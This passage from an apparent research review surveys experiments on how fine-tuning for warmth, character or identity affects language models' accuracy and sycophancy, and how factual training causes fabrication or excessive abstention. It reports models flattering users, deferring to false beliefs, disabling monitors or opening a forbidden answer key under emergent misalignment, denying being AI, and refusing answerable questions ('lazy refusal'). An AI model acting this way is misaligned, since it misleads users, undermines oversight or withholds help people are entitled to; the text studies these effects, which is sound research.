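The bound is encouraging for role and facts. Suppose a tenth of the role prompts also appear in the facts data, and the target answers differ by a KL divergence of 0.5. With λ = 1, the facts loss rises by at most 0.05. If the shop rewrites the shared examples so that each target answer is both correct and in role, like reply C, the bound falls to zero.

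But this result assumes that the model can represent the ideal answers exactly and that training finds the best solution. The proof compares the trained model with an imaginary one that gives the perfect task answer on task prompts and the perfect safety answer on all others. Interference through shared weights, which is the main worry when one fine-tuning run changes other behaviours, can't occur in such a model. The theorems also give only upper limits on the damage, so they don't show that any damage is unavoidable, despite the word "fundamental" in the title.

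The other way is to keep the weights within a distance ε of the original model. The safety loss can then rise by at most L·ε, where L is how steeply that loss changes near the starting point. This method needs no safety data, but it requires L to be small, and a developer who hasn't measured L can't know how large ε can safely be. The matching bound on capability also requires ε to be large enough for a useful step, since the model can't learn the task at all when ε = 0.

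In tests on Llama-2-7B, the loss moved as the theory predicted. Fine-tuning on code, which overlapped little with the protected data, reduced capability less than fine-tuning on general instructions did, and restricting the weights limited learning more than mixing in examples did. But the protected "safety" data was Orca, a general instruction dataset with answers by GPT-4. The experiment measured how well the model still predicted those answers and didn't test whether it refused harmful requests.

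### Behaviours that nobody scores

Every method in this section needs a measure of each behaviour it protects. COVER needs a reward, RACO preference pairs, and the 2025 theory a dataset of right answers or a known slope. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) tries to protect capabilities more generally by steering safety updates away from directions that matter for reasoning, coding and truthfulness. It finds those directions using a small dataset for each capability, so it doesn't specifically protect capabilities that have no dataset.

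Unscored behaviours are a problem because the covariance law applies to them too. Suppose reply A in the kettle example also flatters the customer and reply B doesn't. Nobody rewards flattery, but its covariance with the combined score is +0.031, so it rises from 50% of replies to 53% in one step and to 92% in twenty, while identity improves in the training logs. A similar effect may have contributed to the excessive flattery of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's release tests did not track flattery.

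A developer could check for this without adding a new objective by scoring a sample of the training replies for flattery, invented policies or lost roles and computing each score's covariance with the reward. A clearly negative covariance for accuracy would be a reason to pause and investigate. A positive one would offer only limited reassurance, because accuracy on MATH-500 fell without such a warning. None of these experiments rewarded an assistant for keeping its identity, so how that reward varies with factual accuracy across a real model's replies still needs to be measured.

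## Experiments that train a model's character and measure its accuracy

A shop that wants to know whether role training would make its assistant invent more policies has to rely on related evidence, mostly from experiments that change a model's manner and then test its factual accuracy. The largest of these experiments trained models to be warmer. A friendly sentence can state the same refund limit as a curt one, so this change seems safe.

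### The warmth study

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats donated by ChatGPT users. They drew equally on six types of request, including ones that ChatGPT had refused, so that training would not favour one subject or teach the models to stop refusing. They then instructed GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 replies with empathy, reassurance and the informal language of a close friend, while keeping the content exactly the same.

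They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. They measured warmth by comparing how likely a text is after a phrase such as "My friend said" with how likely it is after one such as "The stranger said". The score rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes. Human raters also found the fine-tuned versions warmer.

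The tests used four sets of questions. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, MedQA comes from medical exams, and Disinfo contains requests to write false stories, such as one about a faked moon landing. The models answered in free text and GPT-4o marked the answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, and the average relative increase was 60.3%.

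Ibrahim and colleagues then repeated the questions with an extra sentence about the user's mood, the user's attitude to the model, or the stakes. They also asked every version with and without a false belief stated by the user, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The table gives their estimates of how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

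| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models' error rate rose by 11 points when the user stated a false belief, but it also rose by about 7 points when the user expressed no opinion. Only about 4 of the 11 points therefore reflect extra sycophancy, and the rest reflect a general loss of accuracy.

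The paper's abstract and the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) both put the rise in errors at 10 to 30 points. That range is above the average rise on any of the four tasks, so it can only describe particular models and kinds of message. The university's summary also gives an example of an error. Asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, an original model said he died in his Berlin bunker. The warm version said that many people believe he escaped and that declassified American documents support the idea.

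The results changed little from the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. In the preprint, the figure for Disinfo is 5.2 points and the relative increase is 59.7%. The preprint also compares the 11.9 points for sadness with a baseline of 6.8 instead of 7.43, which makes the effect look larger. The 6.55-point gap for messages about the user's relationship with the model is non-significant in the preprint but has a p-value below 0.001 in the *Nature* version. Probably the preprint tested whether this gap differed from the baseline gap, and the *Nature* version tested whether there was a gap at all.

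### What the controls rule out

General damage from fine-tuning probably does not explain the errors in four of the five warm models, though it may explain some of the errors in the smallest, Llama-8B. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on the MMLU knowledge test and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

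Reply length explains very little of the increase in errors. The warm replies averaged 734 characters and the originals 877, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 0.32 points fewer errors. Adjusting for length reduces the estimated increase from 7.43 points to 6.99.

To test whether any change of style would have had the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same conversations in a cold style (direct, brief and unemotional) and trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on them (the preprint had only the first two). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. So neither the choice of conversations nor fine-tuning itself can fully explain the effect in these three models. But directness may itself improve accuracy, which could hide a loss caused by the fine-tuning.

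Finally, they gave the warmth instructions to the same three original models in a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Errors often rose here too, but by less and not on every task. They rose most when the user stated a false belief, by 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B.

The system prompts also help address a possible problem with the training data. GPT-4o may have softened corrections or dropped warnings when it made replies warmer, and the models may have learned these errors directly. Ibrahim and colleagues checked 50 of the 3,667 rewritten replies against the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, up to about 6% of the data, or some 200 replies, could still have changed in content. The cold data doesn't settle this, because making a reply colder doesn't call for softening corrections. But a model given only a warmth prompt has never seen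 the rewritten replies, so it can't have copied their errors. Copied errors might still explain why fine-tuning had a larger effect than prompting.

### The same conversations without the warmth

A more direct control is to train on the same conversations with their original replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, using three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Qwen3-8B. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions of it. The first kept the original replies. For the second, they rewrote the replies with the Oxford team's warmth prompt. The third had "adaptive" replies, which were direct on factual questions, firm with mistaken users, professional on medical and legal matters, and warm on personal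 ones.

They also built a smaller set of 4,803 examples, mostly from the training portions of datasets that resemble the tests. GPT-4o wrote a warm and an adaptive answer to each. The table shows the change from the original models, averaged over the three models. The first three columns are in percentage points, and the last is the change in a judge model's 1-to-5 rating of empathy in replies to mental-health questions.

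| Training data | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT, original replies | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.0 | −0.50 |
| ShareGPT, warm | −5.7 | −6.7 | −5.3 | +0.60 |
| ShareGPT, adaptive | −5.0 | −8.0 | −4.3 | −0.38 |
| Test-like data, warm | −0.7 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.05 |
| Test-like data, adaptive | −2.3 | 0.0 | −3.3 | −0.04 |

On average, training on the original replies lowered accuracy as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between casual conversations and factual tests, not warmth, caused the drop. But the effects differed by model on TriviaQA, where the warm replies lowered Llama's score by 6 points and the original replies lowered it by 2. The drops were 9 and 5 points for Qwen3, but 5 and 14 for DeepSeek.

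This conflicts with the cold control, where training on much the same kind of conversation did little harm. Model size may be part of the reason. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't give cold training to Llama-3.1-8B, the only model in both studies. The quality of the replies may also matter. ShareGPT's original replies came from early versions of ChatGPT, and imitating them may make a newer model worse, whereas GPT-4o had rewritten both the warm and the cold replies.

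The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues used a two-option version of TruthfulQA, multiple-choice medical questions and exact matching for TriviaQA. A model that would tell a sad user that many people believe a myth might still pick the right option from a list. Adding emotional sentences to the questions did not consistently widen the gap between warm and original models, but they tried this only with the models trained on test-like data, which had barely become more empathetic by the counselling score.

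The two studies show that a developer can't attribute a loss of accuracy to warmth without also training a model on the same data in its original style. They don't establish how much of the 7.43 points is due to warmth. To find out, someone would have to train the Oxford study's larger models on the original replies and ask them the same free-text questions.

### Attempts to train warmth without the errors

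Training on the warm test-like data hardly reduced accuracy, but it also did not raise the average counselling score for empathy, so it is weak evidence that a model can become warmer without losing accuracy. The counselling score may have missed some of the gain, since other empathy scorers rated the warm models highest in 17 of 18 comparisons. Honesty got worse. Shi and colleagues measured it with a test from the MASK benchmark, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it states as true when asked neutrally. After warm training, the score fell from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen3 and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. With 125 questions, the drop for Qwen3 could be chance, but the drop for Llama is too large for that.

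The adaptive data did better on this test, by 15, 29 and 7 points respectively. Both versions used the same user messages, so the difference came from the answers, and could be due to their tone or their content. GPT-4o wrote the warm answers under a prompt that asked for warmth, and some of them may have been too lenient toward false claims.

About 15% of the adaptive data consisted of firm answers to sycophancy prompts, directly targeting the behaviour at risk. This helped only a little. On questions where the user had stated an opinion, Llama chose a different answer from the user's in 9.6% of cases, up from 3.7%.

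Shi and colleagues also tried a prompt that put accuracy first and allowed warmth where appropriate. It raised Llama's scores from 74.3% to 79.9% on TruthfulQA, from 55.0% to 58.6% on MedQA and from 3.47 to 3.78 for empathy. The Oxford warmth prompt raised empathy more, to 4.67, but lowered TruthfulQA to 57.9% and MedQA to 42.6%.

A single reinforcement-learning run on Qwen2.5-7B rewarded empathy and, with a smaller weight, general quality, which included accuracy as rated by a judge model. The judge had no reference answers to check against. Empathy rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while TriviaQA accuracy fell from 35% to 29% and MASK honesty from 26% to 20%. The TruthfulQA score didn't change. A shop would have much the same problem if it added "be accurate" to a friendliness rubric without giving the judge its returns policy.

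Prioritizing accuracy can also have side effects. *FIGS* (2026) tests eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 conversations that invite flattery and 110 in which the user deserves some support. A system prompt that put accuracy first made all eight models less sycophantic, but it also made seven of them fail significantly more often to give deserved support. About half of the new failures were severe.

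Better data might separate warmth from sycophancy. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes a dataset of replies that share a factual core but vary over five levels of warmth, with the aim of leaving sycophancy unchanged. Word count alone still predicted whether a reply was cold, neutral or warm with 48.3% accuracy, so length varies somewhat with warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, rewarding warmth and accuracy together and training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

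### Cheerfulness and error correction in Gemma

One experiment added data for a behaviour that the training might damage, and compared the result with the same training without that data. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, wanted to change how Google's Gemma 3 27B reacts when a user keeps rejecting its answers. Their main measure is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how frustrated Gemma's last reply sounds. After four rejections of its answers to ordinary requests, Gemma scored 4.58, compared with 0.33 in matching conversations without rejections. It would apologise at length for its repeated failures.

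The experiments used several kinds of fine-tuning. In one, Gemma learned from 6,000 of its own correct solutions to GSM8K problems, narrated in a calm tone, plus 1,500 review episodes in which it found and fixed a planted error. One variant used a neutral tone, and another kept the calm tone but left out the review episodes. Another kind of fine-tuning, character training, aimed to give the model a joyful personality.

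The test for side effects measured how often the models corrected a wrong value in partly finished solutions they were given.

| Training | Change in frustration caused by rejection | Change in share of wrong values repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Calm narration with review | −1.78 | +0.033 to +0.055 |
| Neutral narration with review | −1.20 | About zero |
| Calm narration without review | −1.18 | −0.020 to −0.032 |
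| Joyful character | −2.11 | −0.052 |

Character training reduced frustration the most, but it made the model worse at noticing mistakes. In a second test, with 200 complete solutions that each contained a planted error, the original model caught 81 errors (40.5%) and the joyful model caught 49 (24.5%). A gap this large is unlikely to come from the choice of test problems. It could still be peculiar to this training run, because Jhaveri and colleagues trained the joyful model only once, compared with three times for each narration model.

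A fifth method, training on invented documents that present failure as a normal part of long projects, did far more damage. It lowered the repair rate by 0.227, and the trained model flagged 21% of correct solutions as wrong, compared with 10% for the original model.

The review episodes seem to have protected error correction. With the calm tone, models trained with these episodes repaired more errors than the original model, while models trained without them repaired fewer. The episodes also made the models slightly more likely to flag correct solutions; they flagged 12% to 16% of them. The episodes were separate training data but did not have a separate objective.

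For the shop, the equivalent would be to mix role examples with examples in which the assistant checks a claim against the returns policy. The Gemma results make this worth trying, but they don't yet show that it works. Both the review episodes and the tests used planted errors in GSM8K-style problems, so the models practised something very close to the test. Jhaveri and colleagues also didn't add review episodes to the character training, where the loss was larger. Without review, the narration models' losses stayed within the team's 0.05 margin, while the joyful model's loss only just exceeded it. The joyful model also had a larger adapter, of rank 128 instead of 32, which may have contributed to its larger loss.

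Although the joyful model caught fewer errors, character training also had the good side effect of reducing misbehavior. Jhaveri and colleagues gave each model the same conversations, with seven rejections followed by a chance to misbehave, for instance by opening a forbidden answer key or agreeing with a false claim. The original model misbehaved 65% of the time and the joyful model about 36%.

### Training a model to recognise its own writing

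In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) intervened more directly on what a model takes itself to be, which warmth and cheerfulness leave open. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They used GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B, and their bad examples included harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and unpopular tastes in art and music.

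This training also changed how the models described themselves. Tagade and colleagues asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times. The original models gave nearly the same correct answer every time. Afterwards, most of them named their developer less often and gave many unrelated answers. GPT-4.1, for example, might introduce itself as a fan of opera mixed with country music.

Their remedy was self-recognition training. Each of 2,000 examples shows a news article with two summaries, one by the model and one by Claude 2.1, and the model has to identify its own. They measured the effect by averaging four scores: errors on TruthfulQA, harmful answers to eight open questions, and willingness to disable a monitoring system or frame a colleague in two imagined workplaces.

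Self-recognition training after the bad training reduced GPT-4.1's average misalignment from 0.49 to almost its original 0.03. Factual data unrelated to identity worked just as well. Correct medical advice, correct financial advice and general-knowledge questions each reduced the average to between 0.05 and 0.08. On TruthfulQA, self-recognition training was the least effective of the four, leaving an error rate of 0.25 compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for the others.

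The evidence for identity is stronger when the remedy comes before the bad training. With GPT-4.1, self-recognition training was then the only one of the four remedies that improved every score, while training on correct advice increased TruthfulQA errors. Results varied for the other two models. When Seed-OSS was trained on risky financial advice, earlier training on correct medical advice protected it best, but self-recognition training never made results much worse.

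Tagade and colleagues also reversed the treatment by randomly labelling one of the two summaries as the model's own. This made misalignment worse in Qwen and Seed-OSS, whether it came before or after the bad training. OpenAI's safety checks blocked the GPT-4.1 versions. Tagade and colleagues take the increase in misalignment as a sign that a disturbed identity helps to cause it. However, random labels also teach a model to give arbitrary answers, so the fair comparison would be random labels on a question unrelated to the model itself.

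Readers of an earlier public write-up raised other doubts:

- The write-up relied on TruthfulQA, which mixes knowledge, invention and willingness to deceive, and doesn't check whether a model still writes coherently. The later paper added the other three scores.
- Models might have benefited from any task in the same format. A control in which they picked the longer summary did almost nothing for Qwen and Seed-OSS, which counts against this. It couldn't work for GPT-4.1, whose own summaries were nearly always the longer ones.
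- The system prompt may matter more than the task. When the self-recognition examples and the bad examples used the same system prompt, the protection became weaker in GPT-4.1 and Qwen. Some of the original benefit may therefore have come from the mismatch between prompts and not from a firmer identity.

Another limitation for the shop's question is that the "Who are you?" answers come from models straight after the bad training, so they don't show whether self-recognition training restored the models' descriptions of themselves. An assistant could learn to recognize its own summaries and still claim to be another company's chatbot.

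### Rewarding a model for denying that it is an AI

A much smaller experiment, published informally by its developer, deliberately trained models to stop presenting themselves as AIs. It used GRPO to train Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on roughly 200 questions about the model's nature. A judge model scored each reply on three criteria, and the reward was the weighted sum of those scores. Not presenting as an AI had a weight of 0.6, while engaging with the question and describing a consistent identity each had a weight of 0.2.

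Both models learned to deny being artificial. Mistral usually claimed to be Maria, a Catholic woman from an immigrant family in the United States, but it claimed to be a house cat when the question ruled out being human. Llama claimed to be a range of characters, most of them Americans with outdoor jobs, including a park ranger called Emily.

The reward had no term for having a religion or a job, but its smaller terms probably encouraged these details. Before the developer added the engagement score, the models had settled on flat denials, which avoided any mention of AI but said little else. With that score included, life stories received higher rewards than flat denials. Commenters pointed out that the judge's preferences may have shaped the characters, and one suggested replacing the graded scores with two pass-or-fail conditions. Each model had only one training run, so another run might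 have produced different characters.

The training also changed answers on other topics. On 35 political and social questions, the new versions gave more direct answers than the originals, and more progressive answers on most topics. The developer included five factual questions as a control, but the judge scored the answers for political position and certainty, not accuracy. The life stories are invented, but they concern only the speaker, so they don't show whether Maria would also invent a refund policy.

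### Tone, character and identity

These experiments changed different things, and only some of them bear on identity in the strict sense of what the model claims to be.

| Experiment | What training changed | Test of identity | Test of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Tone | None | Free-text factual questions |
| Shi and colleagues | Tone | None | Mostly multiple-choice and short-answer questions |
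| Jhaveri and colleagues, narration | Tone, with or without practice at review | None | Finding and fixing errors in mathematics |
| Jhaveri and colleagues, joyful model | Character | None | Finding and fixing errors in mathematics |
| Tagade and colleagues | Recognition of the model's own writing | "Who are you?", after the bad training | Two-option TruthfulQA |
| Denial of being an AI | Identity | Questions about the model's nature | None |

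None of these experiments measures both identity loss and fabrication after training meant to preserve an identity. Ibrahim and colleagues define persona training as leaving a model's identity as an AI assistant in place, but they didn't test whether it does. Tagade and colleagues come closest, with a test of each kind, but a two-option test can only measure whether a model picks the false answer, not how often it would make one up. An easy first step would be to ask the existing warm and cold models role questions, since this needs no new training.

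## Experiments that train factual accuracy and measure what else changes

Fine-tuning a model on true statements can make it produce more false ones, so developers can't stop fabrication just by adding correct answers to the training data. Much of the research on factual training is about how to avoid this problem.

### Why correct training data can cause fabrication

*Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training question that asks when John Estes was born, with the correct answer, 1987. A model that has never learned anything about Estes can't recall the year, so the easiest thing for it to learn from the example is to give a plausible year whenever it is asked when someone it doesn't know was born.

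Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted questions by how reliably a model could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on known and unknown facts. As the model learned the unknown facts, it began to give wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, say the study found little harm if training stops early, but in their own experiments training on unfamiliar facts did harm after only three passes through the data.

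In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in longer texts. They had Llama-2 7B write biographies with and without access to retrieved documents, and scored the percentage of correct claims. The biographies written with documents scored 55.4%, and those written from memory scored 39.1%. A model fine-tuned on the more accurate biographies scored 35.7%, slightly below the 37.9% of a model fine-tuned on those written from memory. Preference optimisation made the gap much larger. The score fell to 23.5% when the preferred biographies were written with documents, and rose to 41.6% when both the preferred and the rejected biographies were written from memory.

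### Fabrication as lost knowledge

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that fine-tuning causes hallucinations because learning new facts damages the model's knowledge of old ones. The Estes example suggests a different cause, that fine-tuning teaches a model to bluff.

One experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts such as which country a place is in, 8,000 that it knew and 8,000 that it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before the training. Accuracy on these held-out facts reached 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it memorised the unknown facts. When the unknown facts were left out of the training data, accuracy ended at 95.8%. Two larger models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points lower than when trained on known facts alone.

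To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented places. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points after it learned a million places with realistic names, but by no more than 4 after it learned a million with random identifiers. If the model were simply learning to make up answers or running out of capacity, both kinds should have caused similar drops.

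The damage also rose with how closely the names resembled real cities. Kaplan and colleagues made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces with random characters, and measured how similar the model's internal activations for each kind were to those for real cities. They used each kind in 10,000 new facts.

| New place names | Similarity to real cities before training | Drop in accuracy on known facts (points) |
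|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Their explanation treats the model as a memory that links an internal representation of each place, k, to an output direction for each answer, u. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece changes its score for an answer y to the question about Milan by approximately

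η · ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ · ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two directions align. The last factor decides which old facts suffer. If Bergadena and Milan have similar representations, "Greece" gains ground as an answer for Milan too. Over many new facts, the risk of forgetting rises with the number of facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one.

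The formula predicts the order in the table correctly, but works less well when the number of facts also changes. Using the similarities above, a million random identifiers have an accumulated overlap of about 200,000 (a million times 0.45²), compared with about 5,000 for 10,000 name-like places. The formula therefore predicts that the identifiers would do far more damage, but they did less. The similarities come from the model's last layer, which may not be the right place to measure overlap. Kaplan and colleagues also present the account as qualitative.

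These experiments don't rule out bluffing as another cause of fabrication. Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Their measure therefore can't detect when a model starts inventing birth years for people it never learned about, which is the failure in the Estes example.

### Self-distillation and freezing

Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. In self-distillation, the model first learns the question format from known facts for one pass through the data. A frozen copy of this version then serves as a teacher while training continues on all the facts. The loss is

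task loss + λ · KL(teacher ‖ model)

so the model can learn the new answers but pays for other changes in its predictions. The other remedy is to freeze part of the network. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers and froze the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and seem to do much of the work of storing facts.

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy on held-out known facts | New facts learned |
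|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, penalty on moving the weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| All layers, known facts only | 95.8% | – |

Self-distillation reduced new learning by only about a point, though it also needs known facts for the first stage and a second model's predictions at every step. Raising λ to 1.5 protected old facts better but made new ones much slower to learn. Training only the attention layers almost completely prevented the model from learning new facts, so it suits developers who want to change only format or style. According to an appendix, training all the attention layers doesn't prevent forgetting and only a single component of them should be trained, which contradicts the 93.1% reported in the same paper.

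After the model was trained only on known facts, its accuracy on facts it could only occasionally recall fell from about 15–17% to 4–5%, a drop the table doesn't show. Practice on easy facts may have discouraged the harder kind of recall.

Both remedies also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The base model answered 82.0% of held-out factual questions correctly. By the end of training, ordinary fine-tuning had lowered this to 79.5%, while self-distillation had raised it to 85.2% and attention-only training to 86.0%. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, ordinary fine-tuning scored 50.5%, self-distillation 52.3% and attention-only training 47.2%, all up from 38.8%. The AlpacaEval scores come from an earlier checkpoint than the factual ones, so a single model may not have achieved both.

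The low-rank result suggests that if the shop trained its product catalogue into an adapter, adding a new kettle could overwrite what the assistant knows about an old one with a similar name. Keeping the catalogue in a document avoids this.

### Separate adapters for knowledge and skill

Liu and colleagues went further and gave knowledge and skill separate parameters. Their method, Prereq-Tune, first trains a LoRA adapter on the facts that the later examples will need, such as John Estes's birth year. It then freezes this knowledge adapter and trains a second adapter on the task, such as writing biographies. Since the facts are already available, the skill adapter can learn to use stored facts instead of learning to guess. After training, the developer discards the knowledge adapter and keeps the original weights plus the skill adapter.

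The facts can be fictitious because they are temporary. For each invented person, Liu and colleagues trained several knowledge adapters, each with different facts, and required the skill adapter to write the biography that matched the knowledge adapter in place.

With Llama-3-8B, 45.3% of the claims in biographies of real people were correct, compared with 32.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The biographies also became shorter, averaging 16.0 claims instead of 20.8. That works out to about seven correct claims per biography in both cases, but about 9 wrong claims instead of 14. Accuracy on short questions improved only slightly, for instance from 46.4% to 47.9% on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. Training on the same invented biographies without the knowledge adapter reduced accuracy to 15.4%.

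A further test supports the claim that the two adapters have different functions. Liu and colleagues built two new knowledge adapters with conflicting facts about the same invented people. For example, Mira Telka was an astrophysicist in one and an architect in the other. With either adapter, the model gave the matching answer about 95% of the time, but without one it did no better than a model that had never been trained on invented people.

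A similar arrangement could help with role training. The shop could teach its policies to one adapter, freeze that adapter, and then train the role on conversations that mention those policies, so that role training would not reward guessing. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the shop would still need to give the assistant the real policies afterwards.

### Training on what the model already believes

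If training on unfamiliar facts causes factual errors, a model's own writing may be safer training data than an encyclopedia. *FLAME* suggested this, and *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested it with three 7-billion-parameter models. One version of the training data came from reference texts, mostly Wikipedia. Another came from the model's own texts, after removing the claims that those references didn't support. A third also used the model's own texts, but kept the claims that a probe predicted were true. The probe was a simple classifier that used the model's internal activations.

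The probe version usually won, even though its training data contained more errors than the version filtered against the references. These are the results for Mistral-7B on biographies:

| Training data | Correct claims | Claims per answer | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Reference texts | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Own texts, random claims kept | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
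| Own texts, checked against references | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own texts, checked by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

"Belief" here means only what the probe can detect in the activations. The probe was trained on claims checked against references, so the method still needs some verified facts, but not for every training example.

The probe-trained model was more accurate, but it made only about eight correct claims in each biography it agreed to write, compared with about 19 per biography for the original model. Part of this drop comes from the experiment's design, which cut all versions to the same length for a fair comparison. Selecting claims at random also raised accuracy by nearly 24 points, so writing less and declining more account for about half of the total gain.

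### The cost of saying "I don't know"

Wu and colleagues measured how much information readers lose when a model becomes more cautious. They estimated how uncertain the base model was about each claim in a set of expert answers, deleted the most uncertain quarter of the claims, and compared models trained on the original and shortened answers. A judge model rated how informative each trained model's answers were compared with a reference model's, and was told to ignore whether the answers were true. The results below are for biographies, with the full set of expert answers.

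| Model and training data | Correct claims | Informativeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 50.2% | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, uncertain claims deleted | 70.5% | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 49.6% | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, uncertain claims deleted | 54.4% | 39.7 |

The trade-off isn't universal. On a second set of topics, the same Qwen model became both more accurate and more informative.

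Wu and colleagues also tried keeping the full answers and adding a list of the claims the model was unsure about. Accuracy and informativeness stayed about the same as with ordinary training, but the lists were poor guides to which claims were false. For the Llama model above, they scored 54.2% on a scale where chance is 50%, and even an ideal cut-off on the uncertainty measure would have reached only 64.5%.

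Models trained to respond "I don't know" to questions they can't answer also give that response to questions they can. Liu and colleagues trained a model in the usual way to do this. It responded "I don't know" to 85.3% of the questions beyond its knowledge, but also to 35.5% of the questions it could have answered. Their own method barely improved on this, at 85.6% and 33.6%.

Reinforcement fine-tuning offers more control, since the developer can choose the reward for each outcome. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a moderate reward for abstaining can substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. A common scheme gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) cites earlier work in which three-way rewards of this kind reduced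 hallucination by 19.1%.

The same scheme can teach a model to stop answering. If GRPO samples three wrong replies and one "I don't know" for a hard question, abstaining has the best score in the group and becomes more likely. *KARL* (2026) describes how this can happen so often early in training that the model abstains on everything. All the replies in a group then get the same reward, and learning stops. In agents that search for information, refusing also takes less work than searching. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls the result "lazy refusal" and counters it by lowering the reward for abstaining when the model refuses too often.

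A KL penalty might seem to prevent such a collapse by holding the model near its original behaviour. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why it can fail. If a wrong answer costs λ points, answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), or about 82% for λ = 4.5. Let v be the quantity in the model that controls how readily it answers. The training force on v is

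p(1 − p) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

where p is the current chance of answering, m is the average score from answering, v₀ is the original value of v and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both the reward and the penalty. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so the pull back towards answering disappears along with the reward signal.

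If answering every question would lose points on average, training a model to abstain on hard questions also pushes it to abstain on easy ones, because all questions share parts of the model. In live tests, training made a 1.5-billion-parameter model abstain within ten steps on questions it could still solve. A 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered, but in only one training run.

GRPO also distorts the penalty for wrong answers, because it divides scores by the group's standard deviation. If only one reply in a group of eight gives an answer, its score becomes +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty was. A developer who wanted the model to answer only when it was at least 82% sure would then be training it to answer whenever it was more than 50% sure.

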